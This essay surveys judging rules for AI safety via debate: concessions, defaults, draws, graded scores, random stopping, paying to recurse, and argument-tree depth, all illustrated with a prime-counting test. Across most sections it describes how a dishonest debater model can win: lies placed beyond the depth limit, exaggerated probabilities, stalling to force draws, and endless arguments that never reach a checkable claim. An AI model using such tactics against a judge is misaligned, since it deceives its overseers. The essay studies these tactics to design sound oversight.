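How the debate ended determines what the judge may infer. If the debaters conceded every objection while the counter was still above 0, then under the rules the judge treats those concessions as evidence. The judge assumes that debating any of the objections would more likely than not have shown it to be valid, and that no other claim has an obvious flaw, since the opponent would have pointed it out. For example, if the limit is 2 and the dishonest debater concedes that there is only one prime between 5 and 10, the judge can take this as probably true and add the three primes up to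 5 to get a total of 4.

If the counter is at 0, neither debater can concede or challenge the last objections, so the judge can't infer anything from the lack of a reply. In the test, the honest debater objects that there is only one prime between 5 and 10, and the dishonest debater objects that the honest count leaves out a prime. The judge has to guess, and the false answer wins half the time.

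But the last objection can partly make up for the missing round. A judge with time to test five numbers could follow the honest debater's objection, test the numbers from 6 to 10 and find one prime. Both debaters say there are three primes up to 5, and the rules let the judge accept anything they agree on. The judge would then reach the right verdict without a third round. This only works if the last objection is small enough for the judge to check.

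The judge can rely on such agreements because the rules tell judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. For the same reason, a debater loses if the judge finds compelling evidence that it lied. Barnes and colleagues admit that the assumption may be false, but they care about the incentive it creates. If judges who make this assumption prefer honesty to any dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best way to play, and it doesn't matter how they judge a debate between two liars. It may matter during training, though, because a model that still lies often may get no reward for lying a little less, and so may never learn to be honest.

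Barnes and colleagues were also "pretty sure" that their instruction about conceded objections was wrong. In their example, a dishonest debater with a 10 percent chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance, say 15 percent. The honest debater would win a debate about that objection 85 percent of the time. But if the objection is minor, conceding it might leave the honest debater with an 88 percent chance of winning, so it is better to concede. Under the instruction, the judge then assumes that the objection would probably have succeeded, although its real chance was 15 percent.

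A better instruction is hard to write because what the judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, and debaters decide when to concede by predicting what the judge will infer.

### Christiano's rule for unchallenged statements

A few months after the OpenAI team published these rules, abramdemski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, questioned whether any simple instruction to the judge would work. The example was a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, with a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The post considers three possible instructions:

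- The judge picks the answer that seems more likely to be true. A judge who distrusts the debaters sees only a few sums that they can check and many that they can't. A judge who expects the first debater to be right believes its total whatever the second debater says.
- The judge accepts every statement that nobody has refuted, as in high-school debate. This rewards whoever has the last word.
- The first debater to say something that the judge can recognize as false loses. A debater can then state a total and refuse to break it down, because every further statement is another chance to get caught.

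All three instructions to the judge fail the prime test. A judge told to pick the likelier answer has to choose at random. If unrefuted statements count as true, the winner depends on who speaks last. If the first debater to say something recognizably false loses, the dishonest debater can avoid losing by saying only "5".

Christiano replied with a rule that depends on T, the remaining length of the debate. If T is 0, the judge makes a best guess after reading what the debaters said. If T is N + 1 and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended every one of its statements in a debate of length N.

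This works by induction, with each length of debate building on the one before. A judge who can count the primes among five numbers can settle a claim about five numbers with T at 0. With T at 1, a debater can claim a total for ten numbers and give a separate count for each half. If the opponent accepts both counts, the judge can accept them too and add them up, because the opponent could have challenged either one and the judge would have decided that five-number debate correctly. The same reasoning covers 20 numbers with T at 2 and more than a million with T at 18, and the judge never has to count the primes among more than five.

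The induction assumes that an opponent would notice a false count and expect to gain by challenging it. Christiano said this isn't true early in training, when debaters miss many errors. Even at the end of training, the lack of a challenge only shows that neither debater expects to win by a significant margin in a debate of length N. An opponent who knows that the total is wrong, but not which half contains the error, might gain little by challenging it. Christiano said the open research question is basically what a judge can infer when two answers both survive at depth N.

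With no depth left (T = 0), a judge should infer very little. If a debater says "X because Y and Z", Christiano wants the judge to accept X only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. Otherwise "I don't know but I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X". In the test, the dishonest debater says that there are 5 primes up to 10 because there are 3 up to 5 and 2 above 5. The addition is correct, but the judge has no more reason to believe that there are 2 above 5 than to believe the honest debater, who says there is 1.

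But the honest debater can choose a better argument. The number 1 isn't prime, even numbers above 2 are divisible by 2, and 9 is three times three. That leaves 2, 3, 5 and 7. A judge who knows what a prime number is can follow this without further debate, and no similar argument produces a fifth prime. Under Christiano's rule, a debater who justifies an answer beats one who doesn't, unless the opponent successfully challenges the justification. Good debaters should therefore choose statements they can justify in the remaining depth. In practice, judges were told to assume both answers were reasonable, and the debater whose arguments were simple enough to support conclusively usually won.

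This helps only if a short argument exists. There is one for the primes up to 10, but probably none for the primes in a range of 125,000 numbers. Without one, the judge remains uncertain even if the honest debater knows the answer.

abramdemski also worried about circular arguments too large for a debate to expose, and about argument trees with a flaw too deep to reach. Christiano replied that such arguments wouldn't be convincing, because the judge would be very uncertain about the lowest claims and therefore about everything that rests on them. But a true answer that needs a deep argument has the same problem.

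### Returning to the parent dispute

Under the 2019 rules, debaters never return to a claim once they have moved on to one of its subclaims. In the July 2020 discussion, Christiano described a newer version in which the debaters return to the original claim X after debating a subclaim Y. They can then make new arguments, and one of them may realize it should concede. A debater who made an untenable claim about X is eventually penalized for it, in addition to whatever it won or lost in the debate about Y.

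Letting the last round decide the debate saves the judge time, but it means that one badly chosen subclaim can make a true answer lose. Barnes and Christiano found such a weak point in an argument tree for the correct answer to "Three bergs", one of their physics problems. The honest debater would probably have lost if the debate had reached one particular subclaim, because the tree's writer hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. To repair the argument, the honest debater would have had to rewrite that part to cover gravity and the buoyancy from both water and air.

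In the prime test, the honest debater could use a return to abandon the split into halves. After an inconclusive debate about the numbers up to 10, it could go back to the numbers up to 20 and cross out 1, the even numbers above 2, and the remaining multiples of 3 (9 and 15), which leaves eight numbers. The judge may find this argument easier to follow than a chain of smaller counts. But if every available argument is too deep, going back only gives the judge more to read.

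Without a penalty, a dishonest debater could also use each return to try another false argument. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of fooling the judge, three attempts succeed about 49 percent of the time. Suppose winning earns 1 point, giving up earns 0, and each failed attempt loses c points. On average, another attempt then gains 0.2 points and loses 0.8 × c, so a penalty above 0.25 points would discourage the debater from trying at all.

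However, the penalty also requires a judge to decide that the earlier claim was untenable, and a subdebate that runs out of depth may not show this. If the judge guesses, they will penalize honest debaters about as often as dishonest ones.

### Graded scores

The judge can also express uncertainty through the score instead of naming a winner. Vanessa Kosoy, who replied to the same post, suggested that the judge estimate the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> that the first and second debaters' answers, respectively, are correct. The first debater gets p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub> points and the second gets p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>. In the test, both get 0. If the judge leans slightly toward the false answer, 60 to 40, the dishonest debater gets 0.2 points and the honest one loses 0.2. If the judge had to name a winner, the same small mistake would make the dishonest debater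 win outright.

Debaters may also need to state probabilities themselves, since even an honest expert is often unsure. Barnes and Christiano noticed that naming a winner then rewards exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest debater says 99.99 percent. The dishonest debater's number looks better whenever the claim is true, which is 98 times out of 100, so a model that learns to win as often as possible will learn to exaggerate.

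They solved this by training debaters to maximize their expected score under a proper scoring rule instead of their chance of winning. A proper scoring rule gives a debater the highest average score for stating the true probability. A standard example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to what turned out to be true. The best possible score is 0, and a debater who was confident and wrong gets a very low one.

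When a debate is truncated, nobody finds out whether the claim was true. One option is to average the scores for the two possible outcomes, weighted by the judge's probability that the claim is true. The table shows how this changes the incentive when that probability is 50 percent.

| Probability the debater states | Average score if the claim is true 98% of the time | Score with a 50/50 judge |
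|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | −0.18 | −4.61 |
| 98% | −0.10 | −1.97 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If the correct answer is later revealed and used for scoring, a debater who is 98 percent sure gets the best average score by reporting 98 percent. Scoring against the judge's opinion instead rewards debaters for predicting the judge. When the judge is evenly split, a debater scores best by reporting 50 percent, even if they know the right answer.

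In the prime test, suppose the honest debater is 99 percent sure that there are 4 primes, and the dishonest debater says it is 99 percent sure that there are 5. If the judge is split 50/50 between them, they get the same score and neither wins. Both would have scored better by saying 50 percent.

The dishonest debater can win even when the judge strongly favors the honest one. In a partly expanded argument tree for a true answer, Barnes and Christiano found that the largest disagreement about any of the lowest claims was between about 100 percent and 96 percent. To favor the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Under the logarithmic score, if the honest debater says 99.99 percent and the dishonest one says 96 percent, the honest debater scores better only if the judge is more than 99.3 percent sure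 that the honest debater is right. A judge who is 95 percent sure would still give the dishonest debater the higher score.

Separate probabilities can also misrepresent what a debater knows. An honest debater may be certain that two subclaims can't both be true, but have no idea which is false. If it gives each one a 50 percent chance, the judge might conclude that there is a 25 percent chance both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters answer each question on the assumption that the previous answers in the same argument were correct. The debater can then give the first subclaim a 50 percent chance, and the second a 0 percent chance if the first is true. From these answers the judge can tell that the argument fails, even though the debater can't say where.

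### When the claimant wins by default

A default decides the result when the judge has no verdict of their own. The simplest default gives the claimant the win if nobody objects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) summarizes the step-by-step protocol as working this way, with debater A winning if debater B never stops the debate to dispute one of A's probabilities.

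Their full statement of the protocol has a different rule, which matches the 2023 original by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. If B never stops the debate, the judge accepts the last bit of the computation as the answer. A wins only if that bit is 1, meaning "yes".

The rule for deciding the winner at the depth limit matters when A makes a false claim but describes every step correctly. Suppose A claims that a computation answers "yes" at least two thirds of the time, when it does so only a quarter of the time. A can give accurate probabilities at every step, so B has nothing to object to. A would win every time if it won by default, but only about a quarter of the time if the last bit decides.

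The rule about the last bit can also make an honest A lose. If the computation answers "yes" three quarters of the time, A's claim is true, but the last bit will still be 0 in about a quarter of debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes such errors less likely.

Defaults matter even more once a system is in use. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the two models, A and B, continue to debate after training, but without human judges. Users trust A's output unless B points out a flaw, so there is no judge to catch a flaw that B misses.

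In the prime test, the opponent has objected but has no rounds left to prove the objection. If the claimant wins unless the opponent proves an objection, the false claim of 5 and the true claim of 4 both win.

### When the claimant has to prove the claim

A format can instead make the claimant lose unless the judge can confirm the claim. Under this rule, the claimant in the prime test loses whether the claim is 5 or 4.

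In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the claimant, Alice, can lose before the debate reaches its last level. At each level, she breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. She loses immediately if her answers don't add up to her claim, or if a small number of errors among them could overturn it. At the last level, she loses if her answer differs from the judge's.

For example, suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most published papers on the subject support it. If she says that 50 of 99 papers do, she loses as soon as Bob, the second debater, shows that one mistake would change the result, even if all 50 papers support her. Li and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that people should distrust an argument that depends on vague human judgments and that a single mistake could overturn. But the literature may really be split 50 to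 49, and then Alice loses despite giving a true answer unless she has a more robust argument.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) contains a similar default for mathematics problems. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model using another model's judgments. In one version, the judge sees only Alice's side but knows that Bob wins if her final answer is wrong. Alice may use standard undergraduate facts without proof. If she cites a more advanced theorem without a complete proof, the judge must mark her solution incorrect. The judge's instructions include a warning that Alice might cite results that don't exist.

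A correct solution can fail under this rule because it relies on a real theorem with a long proof. But without the rule, Alice could avoid any difficult step by inventing a theorem. The judge also decides which facts are standard, so Alice may not know in advance how much she has to prove.

When both sides make claims, a dishonest debater may be able to choose who benefits from the default. The OpenAI rules allow this because they let the dishonest debater pick the objection for the next round. If claimants lose by default, it can choose one of the honest debater's subclaims and keep objecting until the depth runs out. If claimants win by default, it can choose one of its own subclaims. A default that looks cautious for the original question can therefore favor the dishonest debater several levels down.

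### Draws

A judge who can't decide can also declare a draw. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the judge is a language model called the adjudicator. Whenever one model challenges another's belief and the other replies, the adjudicator scores both sides on logic and ethics, then rules that the challenge is valid, the reply is valid, or the dispute is unresolved.

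In the prime test, a draw matches what the judge knows more closely than a win for either side. Once a system is in use, its operators could send unresolved questions to an expert or refuse to act on the answer. During training, however, models learn very little from a draw. In the 2020 discussion, Vojta Kovarik suggested that two debaters who give the same answer could draw by default. He thought this might lead to better play in the long run, even though it provides a poor training signal.

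A debater who is likely to lose also has a reason to seek a draw. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. A dishonest debater with a 10 percent chance of winning expects 0.1 points from an ordinary debate, but gets 0.5 if it can force a draw. Barnes and colleagues worried that it could force a draw by delaying, creating confusion, or relying on an argument so long that neither side can find the flaw. The OpenAI rules have no official draw, but a judge who has to guess gives the dishonest debater the same 0.5 points on average.

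Giving both sides nothing for a draw would remove this reward. But the dishonest debater could still keep an honest opponent from winning, and training would then discourage the honest debater from defending true answers that are easy to obscure.

### Expired clocks in blockchain rollups

Many blockchain rollups use a form of halving to settle disputes over real money. A rollup processes transactions away from a main blockchain and posts the results there. Two parties who disagree about a result keep halving the dispute until one step remains, and the main blockchain runs that step. The number of halvings is known in advance, so the parties can run out of time but not depth. A party that fails to respond before its clock expires loses, whether or not its claim was true. This rule is fair if an honest party can always respond in time, but it offers little help when a debate reaches its depth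 limit, because both debaters may have responded to everything without reaching a claim that the judge can check.

### Comparing the rules

The table shows what each rule does in the prime test with a judge who can't tell whether there are 5 primes or 4.

| Rule | False claim of 5 | True claim of 4 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI arbitration at depth 0 | Wins half the time | Loses half the time | Accepting false answers and rejecting true ones |
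| Last word wins | Wins if its defender speaks last | Loses if its opponent speaks last | Either error, depending on the speaking order |
| Christiano's rule at T = 0 | Gains little belief | Wins if a short, self-evident argument exists | Rejecting true answers that need a deep argument |
| Return to the parent dispute | Gets another attempt, possibly with a penalty | Can win with a better argument | Accepting false answers if the penalty is too small |
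| Score based on the judge's probability | Same score as the true answer | Same score as the false answer | Failing to reward true answers over false ones |
| Claimant wins by default | Wins | Wins | Accepting false answers |
| Claimant must prove the claim | Loses | Loses | Rejecting true answers |
| Draw | Gets half a point | Gets half a point | Rewarding debaters for causing confusion |

The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If a debate decides whether to install a change to important software, rejecting a good change might waste a day of work, while accepting a bad one could cause serious damage, so it makes sense for the claimant to bear the burden of proof.

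The same default causes another problem in training. A model that loses whenever its argument is too deep will learn to give answers that it can defend quickly, even when it could give better ones. Users may then see few false answers but miss many true ones that the model could have given. If the default favors the claimant, the model can give answers that need a deep argument, but it also learns that the judge won't find errors below the depth limit. Changing the default can't remove both problems, because in either case the judge lacks the evidence to tell a true answer from a false one.

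## Fixed last rounds, random stopping and paying to continue

Debaters who know the depth limit know which round is last, so they can plan what to say when the opponent can no longer reply. Abram Demski raised this objection in the 2020 discussion of how to judge debates, after Christiano confirmed that the debaters know the length in advance.

### Claims made too late to attack

The argument works backward from the end of the debate:

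1. Both debaters know how many rounds remain.
2. In the last round nobody can reply, so a debater can make a claim that it could never defend.
3. One round earlier, the opponent has one reply. A debater can safely make any false claim that takes more than one reply to expose.
4. With k rounds left, a false claim is safe if exposing it takes more than k replies.

Step 4 also applies to the first round. If four rounds remain, an answer with a flaw five levels down is safe from the start. A lie that one reply can expose is still risky at that point, but a debater who knows the limit can choose a lie whose flaw is too deep to reach in the rounds that remain.

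Barnes and colleagues had both debaters move at the same time, partly because they worried that whoever moved last would have an advantage. This keeps one debater from answering the other's final statement, but both debaters' final objections still go unanswered.

Christiano disputes the unstated premise that the judge believes the unanswered claim. Under his judging rule, a judge with no depth left accepts only self-evident claims, so a debater gains nothing in the last round from a claim they could never defend.

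This is difficult for the judge. Under the graded score that Kosoy suggested, a late claim that moves the judge from 50/50 to 55/45 earns its author 0.1 points, so even a small lapse restores the incentive. The judge also has to distinguish what is self-evident from what merely sounds right. A layperson may find it obvious that air is too light to matter in a question about icebergs, but the honest argument in "Three bergs" had to account for the buoyancy from air.

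In a later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski describes a judge with a more obvious weakness. An AI system proposes routes for a traveling salesman, and the judge approves any route that the system calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distance. Demski admits that the example is a little absurd, but assumes that people have similar weaknesses and can overcome them if someone explains the mistake. Nobody can explain a mistake made in the last round, though. Telling this judge to accept only self-evident claims wouldn't help, because the weakness makes a bad claim look self-evident.

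### Stopping at random

Demski suggested hiding the end instead. After every round, the debate continues with the same probability. If that probability is 80 percent, the average number of further rounds is 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 4, whether the debate has lasted one round or thirty, so a debater never reaches a point where lying becomes safer.

If a falsehood takes j further rounds to expose, the debate lasts long enough with probability 0.8<sup>j</sup>. The table compares this with a fixed limit, assuming the opponent knows where the flaw is and goes straight to it.

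| Further rounds needed to expose the falsehood | Random stopping, at any point | Fixed limit, 4 rounds left | Fixed limit, 1 round left | Fixed limit, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random stopping puts every falsehood at some risk of exposure, but the risk may be too small to discourage a debater from using one that takes many rounds to expose. Suppose a debater gains 1 point if a falsehood survives and loses 1 point if the opponent exposes it. The debater then loses about 0.02 points on average with a falsehood that takes three rounds to expose, but gains 0.79 with one that takes ten. The penalty for exposure would have to be more than 8 points for the ten-round falsehood to lose points on average.

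If the judge follows Christiano's advice and gives a surviving falsehood no credit, even a 1-point penalty makes both falsehoods unprofitable under random stopping. Under a fixed limit of four rounds, the deeper falsehood would still carry no penalty. Random stopping therefore works better when combined with a skeptical judge than when used in place of one.

The main disadvantage of random stopping is noise. Suppose the judge guesses whenever the debate ends before a falsehood is exposed. If exposing it takes three rounds, a four-round limit always gives the right verdict, while random stopping gives it about 76 percent of the time. If exposing it takes ten rounds, the fixed limit gives the right verdict 50 percent of the time and random stopping 55 percent. That small improvement matters because a dishonest debater who can choose will prefer the deeper falsehood, but random stopping also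 produces many wrong verdicts on shallow ones. In training, two debaters who play identically can get opposite rewards because one debate happened to end early, so developers need more debates to find out which way of playing is better.

Raising the chance of continuing reduces these errors but makes debates longer. For a debate to reach the tenth further round half the time, the chance has to be about 93 percent, which means an average of 14 further rounds. With a fixed limit of ten further rounds, the debate always reaches the tenth.

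Random lengths are also hard to fit into a judge's schedule. With an 80 percent chance of continuing, a judge who has time for five rounds would run out of time in about a third of debates. The designer could add a maximum length, but the debaters would then know the last possible round. A high maximum does less harm because only about 1 percent of debates would reach the twentieth further round.

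Someone who can calculate the depth a problem requires should set the limit there, because random stopping ignores that information. Li and colleagues keep the depth fixed even though they choose each subclaim at random.

Christiano rejected random stopping, saying that debate doesn't seem to work that way. He didn't explain why, but his judging rule depends on the remaining length of the debate, which random stopping hides. The honest debater also can't choose an argument to fit the remaining rounds, and may be halfway through a good one when the debate stops.

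### How long a dishonest debater can keep answering

Hiding which round is last doesn't stop a losing debater from continuing in the hope of speaking last. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski considers a judge who can be fooled by a false reply to any argument, even a sound one. The apparent winner then changes with every turn, and whoever speaks last wins. A debater with no honest arguments left has about a 50 percent chance of winning by continuing and no chance by conceding.

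The essay therefore proposes that the debate end with some probability after each turn, or as soon as neither side has more to say. The judge scores each contribution when it arrives, but some scoring rules can reward lying. Suppose a convincing refutation earns 1 point, the refuted debater loses 1, and the debate has a 20 percent chance of ending after each turn. A debater who convinces the judge with a false reply earns 1 point immediately. If the opponent always refutes the reply when the debate continues, the debater loses that point 80 percent of the time. The debater still gains 0.2 points on average, which is better than conceding.

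Demski's solution was to make the refuted debater lose 2 points. The same false reply then loses 0.6 points on average, so a debater who has run out of honest arguments should stop, and the debate can end early.

However, the larger penalty can also silence an honest debater. Suppose the first debater lies. The second can earn 1 point by refuting the lie, but loses 2 if the first debater then finds a convincing false reply. If that is more than 50 percent likely, the second debater does better by saying nothing, and the original lie stands. Rohin Shah, another researcher, pointed this out in the comments, and Demski agreed that it was a serious problem.

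Shah thought the main question was whether false replies eventually run out. If they do, and the debate is long enough, the honest debater gets the last word. If every argument always has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion can make honesty the only stable strategy, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski conceded that the essay gave little reason to prefer the larger penalty. Demski still expected a clever enough opponent to be able to find a convincing reply to anything, but hoped that false replies would be harder to find than true ones during training.

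A dishonest debater can also prolong a debate forever by expanding its own argument. In Demski's example, one debater says that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The other says that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6, and 2 + 2 must be one less. The judge in this example can't do such sums, so if the opponent disputes 2 + 3 = 6, the dishonest debater can support it with another wrong sum, then support that one with another. The honest argument soon reaches facts that the judge can check, while the dishonest one never does.

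According to Shah, an honest first debater with a finite argument always wins a debate of unlimited length, because every challenge moves the debate one level closer to a leaf. Demski replied that this only works if the debate has to follow the honest argument, because otherwise the dishonest debater can steer it into an endless argument that never reaches a leaf. Random stopping doesn't help, because the dishonest debater can claim that its argument is sound but too long to finish. Shah suggested exploring both arguments in parallel, which would only double the work. But in a debate with at most N levels, the honest argument also has to fit into N levels, and Shah doubted that every true answer has an argument that short.

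### Paying to go deeper

Recursion payments penalize the debater who wants to continue. Barnes and Christiano introduced them to prevent looping. If a randomly chosen debater picks the next subclaim, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it is chosen, and the debate may never reach a claim that the judge can understand.

Under the new rule, a debater pays a small part of its score to choose the next subclaim. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to pay:

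- If neither is willing, the debate ends.
- If one is willing, that debater pays and chooses.
- If both are willing, a random draw decides which one chooses.

In her interview with Filan (2021), Barnes explained why the debaters, rather than the judge, should choose what to investigate. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a layperson can't tell which accusation to investigate, but the physicists may know. An honest debater can pay several times to reach the mistake, then win and recover the cost, while a dishonest debater who keeps searching an honest argument never finds a mistake that would earn the money back. Payments also make it costly to force a draw by moving the debate to a pointless question that nobody can settle.

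The rule doesn't specify a price. To see how the price matters, suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss is worth −1, and an unresolved debate is worth 0. Suppose also that the honest debater knows exactly where the flaw is and pays for every level needed to reach it. The table shows how many points it has left after winning.

| Levels down to the flaw | Price of 0.1 per level | Price of 0.25 per level | Price of 0.4 per level |
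|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −1.0 |

The honest debater should pay to continue when its payoff, minus what it pays, is above 0. At a price of 0.4, it would win a debate over a flaw three levels down but end up with less than if it had stopped. It therefore refuses to pay, and the debate ends in a draw even though the false answer should have lost.

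Whether the price of continuing is too high also depends on the verdict rule for unresolved debates. If an unresolved debate counted as a loss for the honest debater, it would lose 1 point by stopping and only 0.2 by continuing, so it would continue.

An honest debater has less reason to pay when it isn't sure where the flaw is, because if it follows the wrong branch, it reaches a true claim and loses. With a price of 0.1 and three levels to go, paying is worthwhile only if its chance of reaching the flaw is above 65 percent, which requires about an 87 percent chance of choosing correctly at each level. If it has to guess between two branches every time, its chance of reaching the flaw is 12.5 percent, and paying for all three levels would lose it 1.05 points on average.

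Payments also let small exaggerations go uncorrected. Under the logarithmic score, exaggerating a probability of 98 percent to 99.99 percent lowers the score by less than 0.1 points on average, so at a price of 0.1 points per level, correcting it isn't worth another round. This spares the judge many trivial disputes, but an argument that depends on dozens of such claims could still be wrong.

The honest debater can respond to an endless argument by stating its disagreement and refusing to pay. The dishonest debater must then either pay for each further level without ever reaching a claim that the judge can check, or let the debate end with its claim still in dispute. This works only if the judge gives the disputed claim no credit, which Christiano's reply to the last-round argument also requires.

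A depth limit can bring back the stalling that payments are supposed to prevent. Suppose the honest debater needs to choose three times to reach the flaw, and the dishonest debater wastes a level whenever it chooses. Both are always willing to pay 0.1 points to choose, and each has a 50 percent chance of choosing at each level. Only the debater who chooses pays. Without a limit, the honest debater eventually gets its three choices. The dishonest debater pays 0.3 points on average and still loses, for a total of −1.3, compared with −1 if it had accepted the loss at the start.

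With a limit of five levels, the honest debater gets three choices only half the time; otherwise the debate ends without a resolution. The dishonest debater now averages about −0.73 points, including its payments, which is better than the −1 it would get if it let the honest debater go straight to the flaw. A price of 0.25 would make stalling worse than accepting the loss, as long as the honest debater kept paying. But at that price, an honest debater wouldn't pay to reach a flaw five levels down, even if the dishonest debater never stalled.

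## How deep natural-language arguments go

A depth limit of five levels may be generous or far too low, depending on how many levels an argument needs before a layperson can check what remains. The most direct evidence is three unfinished argument trees about physics puzzles. Other researchers have split film reviews, novels and school science questions into trees, but no opponent could keep challenging those trees.

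Depth is also hard to compare between projects, because some count nodes (the claims or questions in a tree) and others count steps of reasoning. The same facts can also form trees of different depths. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, where three statements together support a conclusion. The tree has one level if all three support the conclusion directly, and two if the first two support an intermediate conclusion that then combines with the third.

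### Three physics trees

In the trees that Barnes and Christiano published in December 2020, each node is a question with an answer from each debater. The answers to the subquestions below it should together establish the answer above. Two trees for correct answers had about 30 nodes each, with less than half of each tree written out. A third, for the correct answer to "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch.

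If the missing parts are as dense as the rest, finished versions of the first two trees would each have more than 60 nodes. The number of levels depends on the width and how evenly the branches grow. The table shows the two extremes for a 61-node tree at the widths the OpenAI rules allow.

| Width | Levels if all branches grow evenly | Levels if only one claim per level splits further |
|---|---|---|
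| 2 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 |

Real arguments usually fall in between, because some subclaims are obvious and others need a long defense. Barnes and Christiano also drew trees for wrong answers, one of which first splits the answer into two subquestions. The true width may therefore be closer to 2 than to 4, which would make the trees deeper.

The 21 nodes in the "Three bergs" tree give another rough estimate of depth. If the writer had expanded only the branch that reached a leaf, that leaf would be 10 levels down at width 2, or 5 levels down at width 4. The writer probably expanded other branches too, so the leaf may be higher up.

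Three unfinished trees can't show how deep arguments usually go. They all deal with short physics puzzles and come from one small team that was trying to improve the rules of debate. The team drew the correct trees to compare them with misleading ones, not to measure depth. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, and described it as "fiddling around" with people playing the part of the models.

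The depth also depends on the judge. The debaters knew a fair amount of physics, while the judges were online workers who had passed a short screening test by answering all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and getting at least one easy physics problem wrong. A leaf in these trees is therefore a claim that an attentive person with little physics can check. A physics student could stop several levels earlier, and a less careful judge might never reach a claim they could check reliably.

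An argument's depth also depends on how sure the judge has to be. As noted earlier, judges often needed at least 99 percent confidence in the lowest claims to favor the honest debater. Someone who is 95 percent sure that a floating object displaces its own weight in water might normally accept the claim. If the verdict requires 99 percent, the claim isn't a leaf yet, and the debaters have to support it with something simpler.

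### Film reviews: two levels

Ought's experiment with film reviews is the closest comparison, because the judges hadn't read the reviews and a second expert chose quotations against each claim. The trees had two levels, one from the main claim to its subclaims and one from the subclaims to quotations. They averaged 4.2 claims, or one main claim and about three subclaims, not counting quotations.

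These trees have at most two levels because the researchers set that limit and told the experts to choose claims that suited it. They point out that such small trees could only cover a small gap between the text and the claim. A claim such as "the reviewer liked the lead actor" fits this format, while "the reviewer has become more conservative over the years" would need evidence from many reviews.

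Two levels were often too few, even for the chosen claims. Judges accepted 9 false claims, and overly complex steps contributed to 8 of them. The researchers suggested simplifying those steps, which would require larger trees even though each review was only about a page long.

It isn't clear how much the second level helped. Without any argument, participants guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims. With quotations directly below the main claim, the method was right 65 percent of the time, and with subclaims in between it was right 69 percent of the time. The researchers chose the settings behind both percentages after seeing the data, and some judges of the two-level trees had more text to read. They concluded that the results didn't show a significant difference between one level and two.

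Ought hoped that trees with five levels would work for a larger set of claims, but testing them the same way would take far more work. With 3.2 subclaims per claim, a five-level tree has about 152 steps for judges to check. At 7.5 judgments per step, the average for the two-level trees, it would need about 1,140 judgments, compared with 1,552 for all 49 two-level trees together.

Recursive debate avoids most of this work because the judge follows a single path. Barnes told Filan that if each person in an experiment sees only one part of the tree, a tree with 30 nodes needs 30 people, while a debate about it needs two debaters and a judge. The shallow trees in experiments like Ought's may therefore be due more to the work of checking every node than to the arguments themselves.

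The leaves of Ought's trees are easy to read but only partly checkable, because a short quotation from a review can be misleading out of context.

### Books: three levels

A whole novel can be summarized in few levels of recursion if each level is wide. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a language model to summarize books averaging more than 100,000 words. The model summarized short passages, then combined those summaries into summaries of longer sections, and continued until it had a summary of the whole book.

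An average book had about 200 passages at the bottom of its tree and 20 summaries one level above. The model combined 10 to 13 summaries at the first stage and between 2 and 8 at later stages. Most trees had three levels, and a few had four or more. A typical tree had about 224 nodes in total. Combining four pieces at a time would have taken four levels for the same 200 passages, and combining two at a time would have taken eight.

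This depth comes from the length of the book and the model's limit of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words) that it could process at once. Thirteen summaries of up to 128 tokens each take up to 1,664 of those tokens. A model with room for about 26,000 tokens could have combined all 200 summaries in one step. A judge's reading time limits a debate in a similar way.

A program cuts the book, in page order, into passages of about 600 tokens, preferably at chapter breaks and other gaps. The cuts don't depend on what anyone might want to argue about the book. A book ten times as long would need about one more level at width 10. An argument about a character's motives might need many more levels than a plot summary, even if the book is short.

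People can check the passages at the bottom, but a passage can be misleading on its own. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The model wrote that he was proposing marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking for a dance. In a debate about this summary, the opponent would have to bring in the rest of the chapter, so the passage that looked like a leaf would need further argument.

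Mistakes can also build up over a few levels. In Wu and colleagues' work on summarizing books, workers compared each summary only with the text directly below it, which at higher levels was another set of summaries. They rated summaries of whole books much lower than summaries at any single stage, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next. The researchers also describe books in which love or resentment develops through small details, each too minor to mention in a chapter summary. Adding more levels wouldn't recover details that the lower summaries had left out.

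### School science: a few steps

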